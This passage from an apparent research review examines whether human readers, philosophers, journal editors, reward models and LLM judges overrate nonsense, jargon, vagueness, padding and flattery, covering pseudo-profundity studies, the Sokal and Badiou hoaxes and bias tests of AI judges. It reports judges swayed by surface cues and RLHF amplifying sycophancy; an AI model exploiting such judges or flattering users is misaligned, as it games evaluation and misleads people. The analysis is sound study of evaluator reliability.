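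Tk-Instruct was the exception and rated nonsense below the human average. It also underrated the motivational quotations, so its low scores don't show that it was better at recognizing nonsense. Its developers had trained it on more than 1,600 tasks, including some that involved detecting whether text makes sense. Herrera-Berg and colleagues suggest that this training may have made it overly cautious.

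### Prompts and human feedback

GPT-4's ratings of the nonsense fell to about the human level when the prompt included one or three examples of nonsense and explained that such sentences are not profound because their words mean nothing together. Its ratings of the mundane statements and quotations didn't clearly change. The same prompts did not stop the other models from overrating the nonsense.

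This shows that GPT-4 could separate the nonsense from the quotations more sharply than its default ratings suggested. However, the people in the original experiment got no such warning, so comparing their ratings with these is no longer fair. The examples also used similar vocabulary to the test sentences, so GPT-4 may have learned to mark down words like "karmic" without examining whether a sentence meant anything. Adding meaningful sentences with the same vocabulary would be one way to check.

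Seven other prompts asked for some kind of step-by-step reasoning, such as comparing the statement with a mundane one before answering, but none made a clear difference. Herrera-Berg and colleagues report that they limited the models' output to a single token, the rating. If they did this for every prompt, the models could not write out the steps, so the result is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

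RLHF may have made the inflation worse. Llama-2 with RLHF rated every type of statement higher than Llama-2 without it. Herrera-Berg and colleagues call this a hint, which is fair because they compared only one pair of models. Meta also trained the chat version on example conversations before applying RLHF, so the two versions probably differ in more than RLHF.

*Can AI Be Profound?* (Thomas, 2026), a student project, found a more worrying kind of change in a later model, Llama-3. Thomas gave the model 600 statements, split evenly between literary quotations, pseudo-profound nonsense and mundane observations, and examined its internal representations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). The three categories were harder to separate in the version trained with human feedback. The Llama-2 result suggests a move from judge A toward judge B, whereas a loss of separation could push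 a model toward judge C. But Thomas didn't ask the model for ratings, so her result doesn't show that its judgments got worse.

She also trained a simple classifier on the representations, and it identified the category 98 percent of the time. But the representations differed mainly in how abstract or concrete the language was, so quotations and nonsense were close together. Thomas concludes that models have learned what profundity sounds like without learning what it is. Her evidence doesn't settle this, because a model could represent the difference between sense and nonsense less prominently than abstractness and still use it. The classifier might also have succeeded by recognizing New Age vocabulary.

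### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models still seem to overrate some kinds of nonsense. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes tests by Christoph Heilig, an academic in Munich, on OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. He started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then added film-noir atmosphere, references to the body and technical jargon until almost no meaning remained, and asked the models to rate the literary quality out of 10. They rated even the most extreme versions highly, including with their reasoning features on.

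A high score for literary quality is less clearly a mistake than a high score for profundity, since a poem can be good without making a claim. After Heilig published a similar experiment, he noticed that GPT began labeling some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI modified it to recognize them. If so, a model that does well on published test sentences may not do as well on new ones.

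A 2026 benchmark called BullshitBench tests whether language models object to nonsense. Arena, a site that compares language models, published results for the benchmark's second version, covering 100 questions that use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics but make no sense. The share of questions clearly rejected ranged from 2 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 91 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each clearly rejected 48 percent. Extra reasoning did not reliably help, and it made several families of models worse.

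These results show that some recent models can recognize nonsense in technical language. But every question on the test was nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would score 100 percent. Similarly, Tk-Instruct gave nonsense low ratings because it tended to rate statements low in general. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the answers.

Models can also be too dismissive. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Drivel-ology*, tested models on sentences that look like nonsense but carry an implied meaning, such as a paradox that makes a point. The models often mistook them for shallow nonsense. A fair test of a judge therefore needs strange sentences that deserve high scores as well as ones that deserve low scores.

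### From a saying to an argument

A high profundity rating for a nonsense sentence is weak evidence about how a judge would treat an obscure argument. "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" has no premises and no conclusion, so a judge has no inference to check and little to go on except how it sounds. Judges are also asked how profound the sentence is, not whether it means anything, which encourages generous ratings. But if an argument has one obscure premise, a careful judge can ask what the premise would have to mean for the conclusion to follow, and mark the argument down if no plausible meaning would do.

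The sentences also aren't minimal pairs, because the nonsense and the quotations differ in vocabulary and familiarity as well as in whether they mean anything. Pennycook and colleagues themselves wanted more closely matched controls. A better experiment could use two versions of an argument like the one about Aunt Dahlia. One would contain a plain but inadequate premise linking her beliefs to what Bertie ought to do, and the other would replace that premise with "Dahlia's believing is the place where the ought arrives". If judges found the second version more convincing, they would be giving credit for obscurity.

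Heilig added nonsense to an argument and asked GPT to evaluate it. According to The Star, the nonsense sometimes improved the evaluation and sometimes made it worse. Nonsense should not affect a judge's evaluation, but because the effect went both ways, GPT does not necessarily favor obscurity on average. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the work, doubted that people would be very different.

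## Philosophers and journal editors as judges

Most people in the experiments described so far were students or online workers with no special training in assessing arguments. Philosophers spend years learning to ask what a premise means and whether the conclusion follows. Asking either question should reveal that an equation is irrelevant, so a referee for a philosophy journal may not share the general public's biases. The most direct test would be to give philosophers texts with and without irrelevant content. Hoaxes on academic journals and studies of philosophers' other biases provide less direct evidence.

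### A test with scientists and philosophers

Hopkins and colleagues first found that lay readers preferred explanations that mentioned a more basic science. For *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), they asked 580 people with graduate training in philosophy or one of six sciences to judge explanations containing irrelevant references to a more basic science.

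The design can separate knowledge of a subject from skill with arguments. A biologist probably knows whether a mention of hormones helps to explain why a lizard bobs its head, but for an explanation from physics she has to rely on general scientific habits. A philosopher usually has no specialist knowledge of either subject, but should be good at noticing when a sentence adds nothing to an explanation. If philosophers resisted the irrelevant references and scientists outside their own fields did not, skill with arguments would seem to protect against them. If philosophers did no better than those scientists, knowing the subject would look more important.

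The philosophers' ratings are weak evidence, whichever way they went. Divided evenly, 580 people make seven groups of about 83. If their ratings varied as much as the lay readers' did, the margin of error for each group would be about 0.35 points, larger than the effect found among lay readers. That effect is also in doubt, because Wilson and colleagues could not reproduce it. A philosopher who knows no biology might reasonably give a remark about hormones the benefit of the doubt, whereas she could see for herself that the extra line in the Dahlia argument adds nothing.

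### Philosophers and the wording of a choice

There is much better evidence that philosophers are influenced by other irrelevant factors. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects.

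One of their scenarios involved a disease expected to kill 800 people. Program A would save 200 of them. Program B had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same kind of choice in terms of deaths, so that under Program A, 600 people would die. The facts are the same in both versions, but people tend to prefer the gamble when they read about deaths. These are the shares who chose the gamble in the first such scenario they saw, combining the disease with a similar story about a nuclear accident:

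| | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

Because each philosopher saw a randomly chosen wording, the difference implies that at least about 47 percent of them would have chosen differently if they had read the other version. The effect was not clearly larger among philosophers than among other academics, but the study was big enough that a substantially smaller effect among philosophers would probably have shown up.

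The order of the scenarios also mattered. In one, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone flips a switch that diverts it toward one person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker into its path. Across all participants, 24 percent rated the two actions as morally equal when they read about the switch first, compared with 45 percent when they read about the hiker first. Philosophers were not clearly less affected than other participants. In scenario pairs of this kind, the share of philosophy professors giving equal ratings varied with the order from 26 to 56 percent among ethics specialists and from 42 to 52 percent among the others. With only 99 specialists, the difference between the two groups may be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that specialists are less affected by order.

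Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether familiarity and reflection protect philosophers from these errors. They used famous examples, and 62 percent of the philosophers said they already knew about framing effects. They told half the participants to consider other ways of describing the case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This group took nearly twice as long as the others but was just as susceptible to the errors.

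When people read a second scenario, their answers moved toward those given to the opposite wording, as if the first scenario had anchored them. This counts against the psychologist David Mandel's suggestion that people may be responding sensibly to the wording, because "200 people will be saved" can mean *at least* 200. If he were right, the wording should have mattered as much in the second scenario as in the first.

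Errors about particular cases would matter more for philosophy if they spread to general principles, because arguments often rest on principles. The evidence that they spread is mixed. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the scenarios changed how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which treats harming someone as a means as worse than harming them as a side effect. In the larger study, order made no clear difference (59 percent accepted the doctrine after one order and 62 percent after the other). But philosophers' views on whether it is worse to harm someone face to face did shift, depending on whether they had read about pushing a person or dropping one through a trapdoor.

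The study rules out the assumption that philosophers must be immune to such effects because they are trained to reason, but it doesn't show that they favor formalism. The participants decided what to do or judged how bad an action was, and weren't asked to evaluate an argument. Both versions of the disease scenario were in plain English. Someone swayed by the word "die" could still give no credit to an equation that adds nothing to an argument.

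### The expertise defense

These results belong to a dispute about whose intuitions count in philosophy. Experimental philosophers had found that ordinary people's verdicts on philosophical examples can vary with irrelevant details. Timothy Williamson and Kirk Ludwig have defended versions of the *expertise defense*, which holds that this doesn't threaten philosophers' verdicts because philosophers understand the concepts and theories better. Jonathan Weinberg and three colleagues replied in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* (2010) that nobody had shown that philosophical training improves such judgments, and that philosophers should stop appealing to expertise until someone did. Schwitzgebel and Cushman are still inclined to think that enough expertise would protect people from such effects, but they could find no sign of it.

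The dispute is mostly about verdicts on cases, and grading an argument is a different skill. The evidence on that skill is more favorable to philosophers. In a 1991 study reviewed by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, Deanna Kuhn found that philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. Jonathan Livengood and colleagues found that philosophers did better on short math problems with a tempting wrong answer.

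Philosophers may reason well because people who already do so are more likely to enter the field, rather than because of their training. In another study, a 40-hour course in formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on a standard reasoning puzzle. Good referees are equally useful to a journal whether they learned the skill or already had it. But someone who is good at evaluating ordinary arguments might still be too generous to a bad one that looks technical, and tests of general reasoning can't rule that out.

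### Sokal's article in *Social Text*

Hoaxes get so much attention partly because questionnaires don't show what editors do with a whole article. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published "Transgressing the Boundaries: Toward a Transformative Hermeneutics of Quantum Gravity" in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies. Three weeks later he announced that it was a parody. He wanted to find out whether a leading journal would publish an article full of nonsense if it sounded good and flattered the editors' ideological preconceptions (quoted in Electronic Book Review's *sokal text*).

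Some of the nonsense was mathematical. Sokal compared liberal feminists, content with legal equality and being "pro-choice", to mathematicians content with a set theory that contains an axiom of equality and the axiom of choice. In Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), a collection of responses to the hoax, the philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel explained the axiom of choice. According to this axiom, for any collection of non-empty sets that don't overlap, some set contains exactly one member of each, which has no connection with abortion. They concluded that only complete incompetence could explain the editors' decision to publish.

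The editors had a different explanation. In a statement that Windward (1996) forwarded to an academic mailing list, co-editor Andrew Ross said they had found the article "a little hokey" from the start and would have rejected it if a humanist or social scientist had written it. They had asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophy and most of the footnotes, and he had refused. They set the article aside, then used it months later in a special issue on disputes about science, as an example of how a physicist might approach postmodern philosophy. *Social Text* had no outside referees. Thirty years later, the other co-editor, Robbins, recalled in *Belittled Magazine* that the article had received only four readings, all positive.

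If Ross's account is right, the jargon and footnotes counted against the article, while the author's profession counted in its favor. The case would then more closely resemble the experiment by Hoogeveen and colleagues, in which people found nonsense more credible from a physicist than from a guru. But Ross was writing after the hoax had embarrassed him, so he had a strong reason to deny that the article had impressed anyone. In *Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial*, Sokal questioned Ross's explanation and said that their correspondence contradicted parts of the chronology.

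Both sides say politics helped get the article accepted. Robbins, in *On Being Hoaxed*, conceded that the editors should have consulted a physicist and had let the article through as awkward but "politically convenient". Sokal (1997), in *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove*, attributes its acceptance to his credentials and apparent politics, and adds that the editors admitted they couldn't understand the physics. The editors could have accepted the article for these reasons without admiring its prose.

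Editors can also tolerate obscurity without rewarding it. Steve Fuller, a sociologist with an article in the same issue, told Lingua Franca that he hadn't recognized the hoax and had taken Sokal for a sincere physicist who fell back on postmodern jargon because he didn't know the history of his own field. The writing had not impressed him. Another correspondent, Teri Reynolds, thought the editors should have rejected the article for its opacity even if the physics had been correct.

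### The hoax article in *Badiou Studies*

The second hoax is closer to professional philosophy. The French philosopher Alain Badiou holds that set theory is the fundamental account of what exists. *Badiou Studies*, a journal devoted to his work, published an article called "Ontology, Neutrality and the Strive for (non-)Being-Queer" by Benedetta Tripodi, whom the philosophers Philippe Huneman and Anouk Barberousse had invented. Retraction Watch (2016) reproduces the start of the abstract, including the sentence "Sets are what gendering processes by reactionary institutions intend to hold."

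The journal's spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the article had gone through peer review. He blamed underfunding, overworked staff and the experimental nature of the issue, and said future issues would be more careful about "experimental formalism". The journal retracted the article.

Huneman and Barberousse argue that the acceptance was no accident, because the parody reads so much like ordinary writing about Badiou. In their view, words in such writing work as "tags" that echo other phrases from Badiou, and the author connects them by free association instead of inference. They also think much of the admiration for Badiou's mathematical style comes from scholars who know neither the mathematics nor the relevant philosophy. This resembles Sperber's account of readers who take what they can't follow as a sign of depth.

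Their argument supports a narrower conclusion, that the journal's peer review was poor at detecting this kind of nonsense if the reviewers couldn't tell the parody from sincere work. It doesn't show that the set theory helped. The reviewers may have liked the article's politics or its loyalty to Badiou, or they may have approved almost everything they received.

### What a control submission would add

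To know whether obscurity helped either article, one would have to know what the same editors would have done with a clear version. Here are three imaginary journals:

| | Chance of accepting the obscure version | Chance of accepting the clear version |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards obscurity | 60% | 30% |
| Indifferent to it | 60% | 60% |
| Dislikes it | 60% | 90% |

An obscure hoax has the same chance of acceptance at all three types of journal, so its acceptance is not evidence of which type a journal is. Sokal calls his experiment "admittedly uncontrolled" and says that little follows from the mere fact of publication. He thinks the article's quotations, which are real passages by prominent intellectuals, are more important evidence.

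Sokal's question also combined two conditions, sounding good and flattering the editors. He submitted one version of the article, but separating the effects of these conditions would take four, or eight if his position as a physicist counts as a third condition. The public is also less likely to hear about failed hoaxes, since an author whose parody is rejected has much less of a story to tell.

A control would be hard to write for either hoax, because nonsense can't be made clear. Stated plainly, the claim about the axiom of choice is obviously absurd, so an editor might reject it for its absurdity rather than its plain style. An experimenter would do better to start with a weak but meaningful argument and make one copy harder to follow. Distinguishing the two imaginary journals would still take many papers. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 60 and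 30 percent requires about 42 independent decisions on each version.

### What to expect from a referee

None of these studies had professional philosophers grade philosophical arguments that differed only in their formalism or obscurity, though an experimenter could do this with matched critiques of the same argument. For now, any estimate of philosophers' bias has to rely on studies of other readers. The scientists in Eriksson's experiment did not clearly give higher ratings when a meaningless equation was added, and the experts in Väth and colleagues' study gave no extra credit for irrelevant neuroscience. Philosophers who work with modal logic every day would probably be similarly unimpressed by an unnecessary modal operator.

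But philosophers borrow technical material from many subjects, and a referee who is fluent in modal logic may know no quantum mechanics. That referee may judge a paper that uses quantum mechanics more like Eriksson's readers from the humanities and social sciences, who did favor the abstract with the equation. If the bias exists among philosophers, I expect it mainly where the notation comes from a field the referee hasn't studied.

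An editor can ask someone from another field to check material that draws on it, as Robbins admitted *Social Text* should have done. This works less well for obscure prose. A mathematician could have checked the set theory in the Tripodi article, but the natural judges of the rest were Badiou specialists, and the article had already passed review at a journal devoted to him.

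## Jargon and vagueness in the judgments of reward models and LLM judges

Researchers have tested language models on matched texts with and without jargon, but nobody seems to have asked philosophers to grade such texts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models and three LLM judges on five features of an answer: length, lists, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. It also collected people's choices on the same pairs of texts, so the models' preferences can be compared with people's.

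### Pairs made by rewriting twice

For each question, the team had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it with more jargon, and then rewrite that version in plain language. They compared only the two rewrites. A model asked to add jargon may also smooth an awkward sentence or drop a caveat, so a comparison with the original would mix the effects of those changes with the effect of the jargon. Comparing two rewrites should mostly cancel out the effects of such changes.

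They don't cancel completely. In the team's illustration, the plain version says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the jargon version says that it "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". Adipocyte lipolysis is the breakdown of fat in fat cells, so the jargon also adds a mechanism.

For vagueness, one version covers many aspects without detail, and the other covers the most relevant aspect in depth at about the same length. A typical vague sentence is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." This sentence isn't very informative, but it isn't obscure, because any reader can tell what it means.

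For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the majority decided which answer was preferred. The jargon questions came from users of a public chatbot site, and the raters were hired through an online recruitment service. The vagueness questions were mostly about research on language technology and needed specialist knowledge, so members of the team rated those answers. They were hardly neutral, because they already considered it a clear flaw to prefer vague answers to such questions.

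### Skew and miscalibration

Let *m* be 1 if the model prefers the version with the feature and 0 if it prefers the other. For a reward model, this means checking which version gets the higher score. Let *h* be 1 if most of the human raters preferred the version with the feature, and 0 otherwise. Over *N* pairs, the two measures are:

> Skew = (1/*N*) Σ *m*
> Miscalibration = (1/*N*) Σ |*m* − *h*|

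Bharadwaj and colleagues define skew as how often a model chooses the version with the feature, and miscalibration as how often it disagrees with the human majority. (Elsewhere, calibration means how closely a judge's stated probabilities match how often it is right.) They want miscalibration to be zero and the model's skew to be close to the human skew.

Here are three imaginary judges and ten pairs, where J means a choice of the jargon version and P the plain one:

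| | Choices on pairs 1 to 10 | Skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | J J P P P P P P P P | 20% | |
| Judge X | J P J J J J P P P P | 50% | 50% |
| Judge Y | P P J J P P P P P P | 20% | 40% |
| Judge Z | P P P P P P P P P P | 0% | 20% |

Judge X chooses jargon on five pairs and disagrees with people on pairs 2 to 6. Judge Y chooses jargon exactly as often as people do, but on different pairs, so low miscalibration doesn't prove that a judge can tell when jargon is appropriate. Judge Z never chooses jargon and still agrees with people most often.

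### What the models chose

The reward models resembled Judge X. On average they chose the jargon version in 47.5 percent of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9 percent, and miscalibration was above 50 percent. The models showed almost no preference either way, whereas people clearly disliked the jargon.

The models were also no more likely to choose the jargon version when people preferred it. The three percentages imply that they chose it in at least about 48 percent of the pairs where people preferred plain language, and in at most about 44 percent of the pairs where people preferred jargon.

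Some of that miscalibration comes from the raters, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous vote as full agreement and a 2–1 vote as two-thirds, and the raters' agreement on jargon averaged 77 percent. If three people each chose the plain version 70 percent of the time, regardless of the pair, their agreement would average about 79 percent. The majority's choice on any one pair may therefore be mostly chance, and a fourth such person would disagree with it about 39 percent of the time. The gap in skew between 47.5 and 20.9 percent is better evidence that models and people differ, because chance variation on individual pairs largely averages out.

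The reward models did prefer the vague version, choosing it about 61 percent of the time, much more often than the human raters did. Miscalibration was again above 50 percent. The human raters agreed with one another more on vagueness than on jargon.

Some of the reward models' preference for vague answers could be a preference for lists, since a request for a broad overview naturally produces a list. In the one example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print at length, the vague answer is a series of labeled points ("Data Utilization", "Diverse Applications") and the specific answer is ordinary prose. The same reward models preferred structured answers to unstructured ones in 89.5 percent of pairs. Testing vague prose against specific prose would show whether they still prefer vagueness when neither answer is a list.

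The three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, differed most from people on length and vagueness, and chose vague answers more often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't list jargon among these judges' main problems. Flattery was a larger problem than jargon. The judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

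### How a faint association becomes a preference

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 of its answer pairs for the features. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4 percent of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5 percent. The researchers suggest that the models learned these associations and exaggerated them.

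A reward model can turn a weak association in its training data into a consistent preference. It learns scores that make the observed choices likely, under a formula in which an answer that scores *d* points higher than its rival wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−*d*). If jargon were the only feature the model could detect, and answers with more jargon won 54.4 percent of the training comparisons, the best fit would be a bonus of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 points, for jargon. When two answers differ only in jargon, the jargon version would then always score 0.18 points higher, so the model would prefer it in 100 percent of such pairs (a skew of 100 percent). A judge that matched the rate in the training data would prefer it in 54.4 percent of them.

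The bonus for jargon also outweighs small differences in quality. If the plain answer is better by 0.1 points, it should win slightly more than half the time, but the jargon version will beat it every time.

The data may favor jargon even if the people choosing between answers dislike it. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs with one jargon-laden answer, that answer is the more accurate one in 650, perhaps because knowledgeable writers use more technical terms. Suppose also that people penalize jargon, choosing the more accurate answer 75 percent of the time when it contains jargon and 85 percent of the time when it is plain. The jargon-laden answer still wins about 488 of the 650 pairs where it is more accurate and 52 of the other 350, which is 54 percent overall. A model that can't judge accuracy will therefore learn from these choices to reward jargon.

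In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) call this second route "leakage", because an irrelevant feature gains predictive power from the real quality it accompanies. More data of the same kind doesn't remove the problem, since the association comes from how the pairs were made. Their mathematics covers a simple type of language model trained directly on preferences. It therefore applies to reward models only by analogy, although both are usually fitted with the same kind of formula.

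The models' failure to pick up people's dislike of jargon differs from inheriting a human bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes a case where human raters favor answers that agree with the user, and training strengthens that tendency. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM judges similarly exaggerated a human preference for varied sources in answers to scientific questions. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of sources an answer cited, relative to its rival, raised its chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with human judges and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with four LLM judges. Only the human judges could open the sources.

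Bharadwaj and colleagues' main evidence for exaggeration is a pair of correlations averaged over the five features. Having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a reward model's. These averages are weak evidence about jargon. Models that choose the jargon version slightly less than half the time can't have much of a positive correlation with it, so lists probably contribute most of the +0.36.

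The training data explains the result for lists well, since they had a large imbalance in the data and a large skew in the models. For jargon, the 54.4 percent is clearly different from a coin flip only if at least 500 or so of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon. The data explains the result for vagueness worst. Vagueness had about the same correlation with people's choices in the training data as in the experiment, where the raters preferred specific answers, so a model that merely exaggerated the data should have disliked vagueness too. The imbalance in favor of lists could explain this mismatch if the vague answers tended to be lists.

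### Training on counterexamples

To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The new pair taught the model that the original winner was better than a jargon-laden version of the loser. They trained each reward model further on 750 such counterexamples for jargon, plus 250 ordinary pairs, and on 1,000 counterexamples for vagueness. These were the changes, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

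| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.1 (about −31 to −3) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.8 (about −36 to −9) |

The models' average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. In another version, the team trained each model on counterexamples for jargon, vagueness and length together. The models then chose answers with jargon in just over 23 percent of pairs, close to the 20.9 percent for humans, and vague answers in 38.5 percent.

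The method didn't help with every feature. Training against lists raised miscalibration on lists from 12.6 to 17.3 percent, and training against flattery raised it on flattery from 40.6 to 44.4 percent, though neither increase is statistically clear. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection, since the original models chose lists about as often as people did and chose flattering answers less often than people did.

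The same thing could happen with jargon in philosophy. In every counterexample the added jargon belongs to the losing answer, so the reward model can learn to penalize technical language rather than ignore it. It might then mark down an argument for using a technical term that the argument needs. The test would not reveal this, because Judge Z, which always chooses the plain version, also has low miscalibration. GPT-4o also wrote the jargon for both the training pairs and the test pairs, following the same instructions, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing GPT-4o's style of jargon and might not carry over to jargon written by people.

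Moya and colleagues use *ties* instead, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature. Each answer is equally likely to be labeled the winner, so the labels don't teach the model to reward or punish the feature. In one experiment, a small language model chose between hotels. Price, distance and star rating mattered, while details such as the age of the building were only associated with quality. The model was then tested on hotels where that association was reversed. It chose correctly 74.6 percent of the time when its training data included 500 randomly selected ties, and 92.1 percent when it included 500 ties on which the original model had shown the strongest preferences. Ties would suit the idle line in the Dahlia argument, since the line should make no difference to the verdict. But they are hard to produce for real arguments, because someone has to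 confirm that both versions are equally good.

Reward models may also be correctable without new training pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how much each pair in the same Skywork data contributes to the model's reliance on surface cues, then retrains the model with different weights on the pairs.

### Technical detail in newer tests

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, ran a test close to the one on jargon, with judges of both kinds. They took pairs of answers that people had already ranked, and had a language model add specific details, numbers and complex terminology to the worse answer and remove them from the better one. They call a preference for such material "concreteness bias". Then they counted how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong:

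| Judge | Type | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model with a prompt | 1.7% |
| o4-mini | General model with a prompt | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General model with a prompt | 45.5% |
| Skywork V2 (two versions) | Reward model | 7.8–7.9% |
| Skywork v0.2, 8B | Reward model | 18.3% |
| Prometheus 7B | Model trained to write judgments | 68.6% |
| Auto-J 13B | Model trained to write judgments | 75.1% |

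Skywork v0.2 is one of the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Its successors did better after training on more and cleaner preference data, which suggests that the data is part of the problem.

Training a model specifically to judge may make it easier to fool. Auto-J and Prometheus are much smaller than Claude, but size doesn't fully explain why they were fooled more often, because two general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reversed only 12.5 and 15.9 percent of their correct verdicts. The results also seem to conflict, because judges favored both specific detail and vagueness. Perhaps both kinds of rewriting make an answer look more thorough.

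### Padding and difficult words

Length shows how much judges differ from one another. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five LLM judges 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, on average 2.8 times as long. On a scale from −1 (always chooses the shorter answer) to +1 (always chooses the longer), the judges scored as follows:

| Judge | Preference for length |
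|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the true values behind the two negative scores could easily be zero. When the shorter answer was cut off partway, each of the five judges chose the complete one at least 88 percent of the time, so even those that didn't reward padding still rewarded completeness. Formatting mattered more, with four of the five strongly preferring an answer with headings and bullet points to one with the same content in plain prose.

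Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system built on GPT-5 models that grades short exam answers about teamwork, ethics and similar skills. They altered 545 student answers and had the system grade them again. Padding the answers by restating the scenario made them 77 percent longer but changed the average score by a standardized effect of only 0.01. Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered scores (−0.24), and adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-confrontational raised them a little (0.16).

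Difficult writing also raised scores slightly. Longer words and sentences raised them by 0.10, and the simplest rewrites lowered them by 0.19. The average rose from 2.89 for the simplest version to 3.22 for the hardest, on a five-point scale. Some of that difference may come from lost content, since the simplest answers were about 13.5 percent shorter than the hardest.

In this unusual system, the language model identifies particular features, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a separate statistical formula turns them into a score. Padding adds none of these features, so it is unlikely to raise the score. Judges of philosophy might benefit from a similar design, with one step to identify the premises and another to grade the inference, although it is harder to list desirable features for an original argument. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test and studied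 only this system.

Reasoning before the verdict may also help. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) padded the worse answer in each pair and measured how consistent a small model's verdicts were. Reasoning first raised consistency from 74 to 83 percent, which still leaves many verdicts open to influence.

### Typed decision models and the placement of a cue

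*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) compared seven LLM judges with eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Five of the LLM judges were current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two were older (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o). A current LLM judge typically costs 37 times as much as a typed decision model, so developers may well use typed decision models to judge text in bulk.

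Lukassen and colleagues counted how many verdicts changed when they altered a prompt, then subtracted how many changed when they sent the same prompt again. They called a judge biased on a test if the difference was clearly above 5 in 100. Every typed decision model was biased on between three and eight of the twelve tests. Swapping the order of the two answers, for instance, affected all eight of these models but none of the current LLM judges.

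None of the tests added jargon, but they reveal a problem with how others have tested it. A judge may penalize a cue instead of rewarding it, which looks like good judgment if the cue appears only on the worse answer. For example, when Lukassen and colleagues added a fake citation to the worse answer, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model rose from 66 to 81 percent, but it fell to 41 percent when they added the citation to the better answer. Similarly, putting padding on the better answer showed that all five current LLM judges were biased against padding, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding.

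Zhou and colleagues added technical detail only to the worse answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.7 percent could therefore mean either that the detail had no effect on its rating of the answer or that the detail lowered it. To find out which, an experimenter would have to add the same detail to the better answer too.

The largest effect came from emotional tone. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99 to 42 percent. Tone may not explain the whole drop, because the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, and clarity was the main difference between the better and worse answers in that test.

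To test whether judges notice bad reasoning, Lukassen and colleagues took the better of two answers to a math or science question and broke its reasoning without changing its correct conclusion. The probability that a typical typed decision model assigned to that answer fell by an average of 0.83. Presentation easily sways these models, but they also respond to the reasoning, at least on questions where each step is either right or wrong.

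## Polished papers and AI reviewers

Most tests of LLM judges use answers a few paragraphs long. The stakes are higher for research papers, because many authors now use a language model to polish their writing and some reviewers use one to write their reviews. The main studies cover empirical and technical papers, so their results apply only partly to philosophy.

### Long words as a sign of quality

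Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints posted from January 2018 to June 2024. Preprints are papers that authors post online without waiting for a journal, and these came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The team used the roughly 265,000 papers posted since 2023 to examine whether complex writing still went with better research once a language model could supply the writing.

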